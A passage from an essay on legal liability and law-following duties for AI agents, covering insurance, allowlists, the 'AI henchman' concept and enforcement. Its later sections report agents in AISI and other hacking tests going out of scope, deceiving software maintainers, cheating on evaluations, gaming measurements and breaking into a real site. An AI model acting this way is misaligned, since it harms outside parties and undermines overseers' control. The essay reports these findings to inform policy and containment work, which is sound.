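Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, written by Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Even without an exclusion, a general liability policy would probably not have paid the wholesaler, because electronic data usually does not count as tangible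 property under these policies. Other insurers see a market for AI coverage. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB, for example, announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026.

A law requiring insurance would therefore have to specify what a policy must cover, or operators could comply by buying a policy that excluded their agents. The legislature would also have to set the liability standard first. A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so if the economic loss rule defeats the wholesaler's claim, the operator's insurer owes nothing. The wholesaler could buy cyber insurance for itself. That policy would pay for the investigators and the letters, but the operator would still have no reason to install the filter.

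### A permission list as evidence of care

An operator accused of negligence will want to show the court its allowlist. Ramakrishnan sees this as an advantage of the negligence standard, because a company's lawyers can tell its managers that following best practice will give them some protection in court. Under strict liability, an allowlist can reduce accidents but is no defence when one happens.

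Suppose the operator had limited the agent to reading web pages and filling in search forms, and software enforced those limits. The agent entered the database by typing the password into a form that the list allowed. The list shows that the operator had thought about risk and acted to reduce it. The court would still ask whether a reasonable operator would have treated login forms differently from search forms, and the filter's $3,000 price suggests that a reasonable operator would have.

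Proof that its competitors used the same list would not be enough to clear the operator. Abungu notes that American courts have often found that an industry's custom fell short of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

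A list can also count against the operator. If the operator had banned the agent from using passwords it found but no software enforced the ban, the wholesaler could use the list to prove that the operator knew of the danger. Knight Capital's unenforced $2m limit would have been similar evidence. However, courts generally do not treat a company's breach of its own rules as negligence in itself, with good reason, because operators would write looser lists if every breach led to liability.

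Yao argues that a user who knowingly switches an agent to an autonomous mode, after a clear and specific warning, should bear more of the responsibility for what follows. The operator should still have to protect outsiders, because the café owner may accept the risk that the agent will order the wrong cups but cannot accept a risk on the wholesaler's behalf.

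## General duties built into the agent

The wholesaler would have had no bill to dispute if the café owner's agent had refused to use a stranger's password. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions, even when their users ask for them or would gain from them. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its user more harm than good, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't search his car. Liability can make a henchman cautious, but such an agent would still break the law wherever nobody was likely to trace the harm.

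### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to treat an agent as a "legal actor". The law would recognise the agent's actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it, but the agent would not become a legal person, because it need not have any rights. A person in a coma already has rights without being expected to perform duties. O'Keefe and colleagues think an entity can also have duties without rights if it can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour. They write that we blame the murderer and not his knife, but that if a knife could sense an imminent murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

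They acknowledge that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. They also wonder whether society could keep withholding rights from agents that had become economically important.

Critics worry that giving agents duties would let companies shift the blame. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers and users would have their own duty to ensure that their agents follow the law.

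Another difficulty is that many offences require knowledge or intention. Courts could infer these from an agent's instructions, the information it received and its written reasoning, much as they do with people. Alternatively, the law could drop this requirement. Suppose the café owner's agent tells a supplier that a rival has offered cups at $40 a case, when nobody has. The agent has made a false statement to get a better deal, whatever it "knew". To avoid penalising honest mistakes, a court could ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

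### What a duty covers that a list misses

Suppose the café owner lets her agent do anything online except spend more than $500 or share her bank details. A supplier has one pallet of cups left, which another café has reserved. The agent finds that café's order number in a public post and uses it to cancel the reservation. Her list of prohibitions doesn't cover other people's orders because she didn't think of them, but a general duty not to interfere with others rules out the cancellation. A strict allowlist would also have prevented it, but would have blocked every harmless step she hadn't listed as well.

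A permitted action can also become wrongful when circumstances change. Suppose her list allows the agent to delete invoices more than two years old, and the wholesaler's lawyer emails to say the company is suing over a three-year-old bill. Deleting that invoice would now destroy evidence, although the command and the age of the file have not changed. An agent that had read the email and followed the law on evidence would keep the invoice, but a classifier that never sees the agent's emails might allow the deletion.

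However, a duty to obey the law is narrower than a duty not to interfere with others. If the traveller's agent holds six seats for one passenger, it may breach the airline's terms without committing a crime or a tort. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to constitutional law and the central parts of criminal and tort law, so an agent built to their design might still hold the seats.

### When the law is unclear

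When a law is unclear, O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule than to act on its own reading, which might be eccentric. The prediction would have to exclude improper ways of winning, such as hiding evidence or bribing the judge, since these do not make an action lawful. American federal judges already make similar predictions when they must apply state law on a point that the state's courts have not settled.

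The method helps little with questions that never reach a court, including many about the powers of government. Its answers can also be unstable. For example, an agent deciding whether to enter a customer's Amazon account would have had to change its prediction when Perplexity won its appeal.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect agents to obey the law perfectly. People take some legal risks, and the law develops partly because they do. But many agents could change their behaviour after a single judge's decision, which would give that judge unusual power. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges should be the first to hear disputes about the law governing these agents.

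### Who chooses the laws

Somebody has to decide which laws an agent learns, and if the operator decides, its choice is itself a list. An operator could leave out copyright law because obeying it made the product less useful. It could also teach the agent whichever interpretation of a law suits its business. Perplexity, for example, could teach its agent that the CFAA allows it to shop at Amazon, though Amazon reads the law as prohibiting this.

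A list of laws still covers more than a list of actions, because a single entry such as "do not commit fraud" applies to frauds that nobody has thought of yet. The operator also doesn't write the laws, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider democratically made law a more legitimate source of limits than the values of a company's staff. They cite the early 2024 dispute over Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 after Google tried to make Gemini's images more varied. People who disagree about what a law means can also go to court, but there is no comparable way to settle a dispute about a company's values.

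These are good reasons to prefer law to company values, but they do not justify any particular selection of laws. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so. The wholesaler could then see that an agent had never learned the law on computer access, but could not make the operator add that law. Only a legislature could do that, and it would then be choosing which laws go on the list.

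### Enforcing the requirement

The requirement could apply to anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent. Courts could enforce it after harm by treating the use of an agent that was not law-following as carelessness in itself. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention Ramakrishnan's proposal to let victims such as the wholesaler recover purely financial losses. Courts could also let a person cancel a contract that a henchman induced them to sign.

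Enforcement before harm occurs would mean testing each agent and allowing only those that scored well enough. O'Keefe and colleagues favour this mainly for government, where liability is often weak. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably cover the damages. If an agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under the federal civil rights statute and the state may be immune.

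They are unsure how much testing the law should require of private companies, since an approval system could obstruct innovation and restrict personal freedom. Such a system would also need tests that predict how an agent behaves in real use.

### How well agents keep to a stated scope

In July 2026, agents went beyond the limits of a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 such actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs, all by two of the seven models:

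| Model | Runs | Runs that went out of scope | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it had not told them what else they could or could not do online. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the conditions differed from those in public products.

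In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived its maintainers. A maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no harm to anyone outside the test, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

The table is weak evidence that Mythos 5 goes out of scope in a fifth of such tasks. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent. Some of the instructions also contained errors that made the task look impossible within the rules. But some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how often agents would do this outside a test.

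A larger AISI study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found the same tendency in a milder form. It counts any action that was out of scope or against the rules of a hacking test, including looking up the answer online. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates for the five models from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Many of these actions would harm nobody, so the rates do not measure how often the models would break the law.

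When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Often the model's written reasoning did not mention whether the action was cheating, which is a problem for courts that would rely on such reasoning to establish what an agent knew or intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face incident realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined in.

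Researchers have also tested whether agents obey actual laws. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave agents harmless requests that they could carry out legally or illegally, and found that current training methods do not make agents as legally reliable as they need to be. It did not cover tasks with several steps. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reports that agents tended to put completing the task ahead of obeying the law.

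### Better training and clearer instructions

Developers already try to teach their models something like a duty to obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid illegal activity, and that Anthropic has trained its models to prefer responses less associated with illegal activity. Both companies' models still went out of scope in AISI's test, so this training was not enough under those conditions.

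Better training could still help. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods make a substantial difference. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI is now teaching agents to stop when a task is broken or impossible. That addresses one common trigger for cheating, but not cases where an agent could have succeeded within the rules. AISI notes that developers have known about this kind of cheating for more than a year, and warns that training it away "may not be easy".

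It is also hard to tell whether training has worked. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) distinguishes an agent that complies with the law from one that regards itself as bound by it, and expresses doubt that researchers can reliably produce the second kind. Agents often find ways to satisfy a measurement without achieving its purpose, so an agent that would break the law for its principal might still pass a test designed to exclude such agents.

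Clearer instructions take fewer resources than new training, and AISI lists the lack of instructions about internet use as one contributing cause. But Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found that stating a rule is not enough. They tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies. Financial incentives, demands from managers and pressure from employees each caused large compliance failures. Mentioning the penalty could make violations more likely, because the agent might weigh the fine against the benefit.

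An agent that has the facts wrong can also break a duty it is trying to keep. In another hacking exercise, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told agents that they had no internet access. In fact, a setup mistake had given them access, and the name of the exercise's fictional target happened to match a real website. According to OpenAI, the model broke into the real site, mistaking it for part of the simulation. A working block on internet access would have prevented the harm, but a stronger sense of duty or clearer rules would not have corrected the model's mistake.

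### A duty alongside external limits

The proposal is more convincing as an addition to external limits than as a replacement. AISI concluded from its own incident that containment should not depend on a model complying with its boundaries. OpenAI has responded to the Hugging Face intrusion with stricter training requirements and tighter sandboxes.

The two protections may fail together, though. Suppose an agent could enter someone else's system in 1,000 tasks, and its sense of duty stops it in 900 of them. If a network filter blocked 95% of its attempts in the other 100, five intrusions would remain. But an agent persistent enough to ignore its duty may also look for gaps in the filter. If the filter blocked only half of the attempts, there would be 50 intrusions. An operator therefore needs to test its filter against agents that are trying to get past it, because a test with well-behaved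 agents would make the combination look safer than it is.
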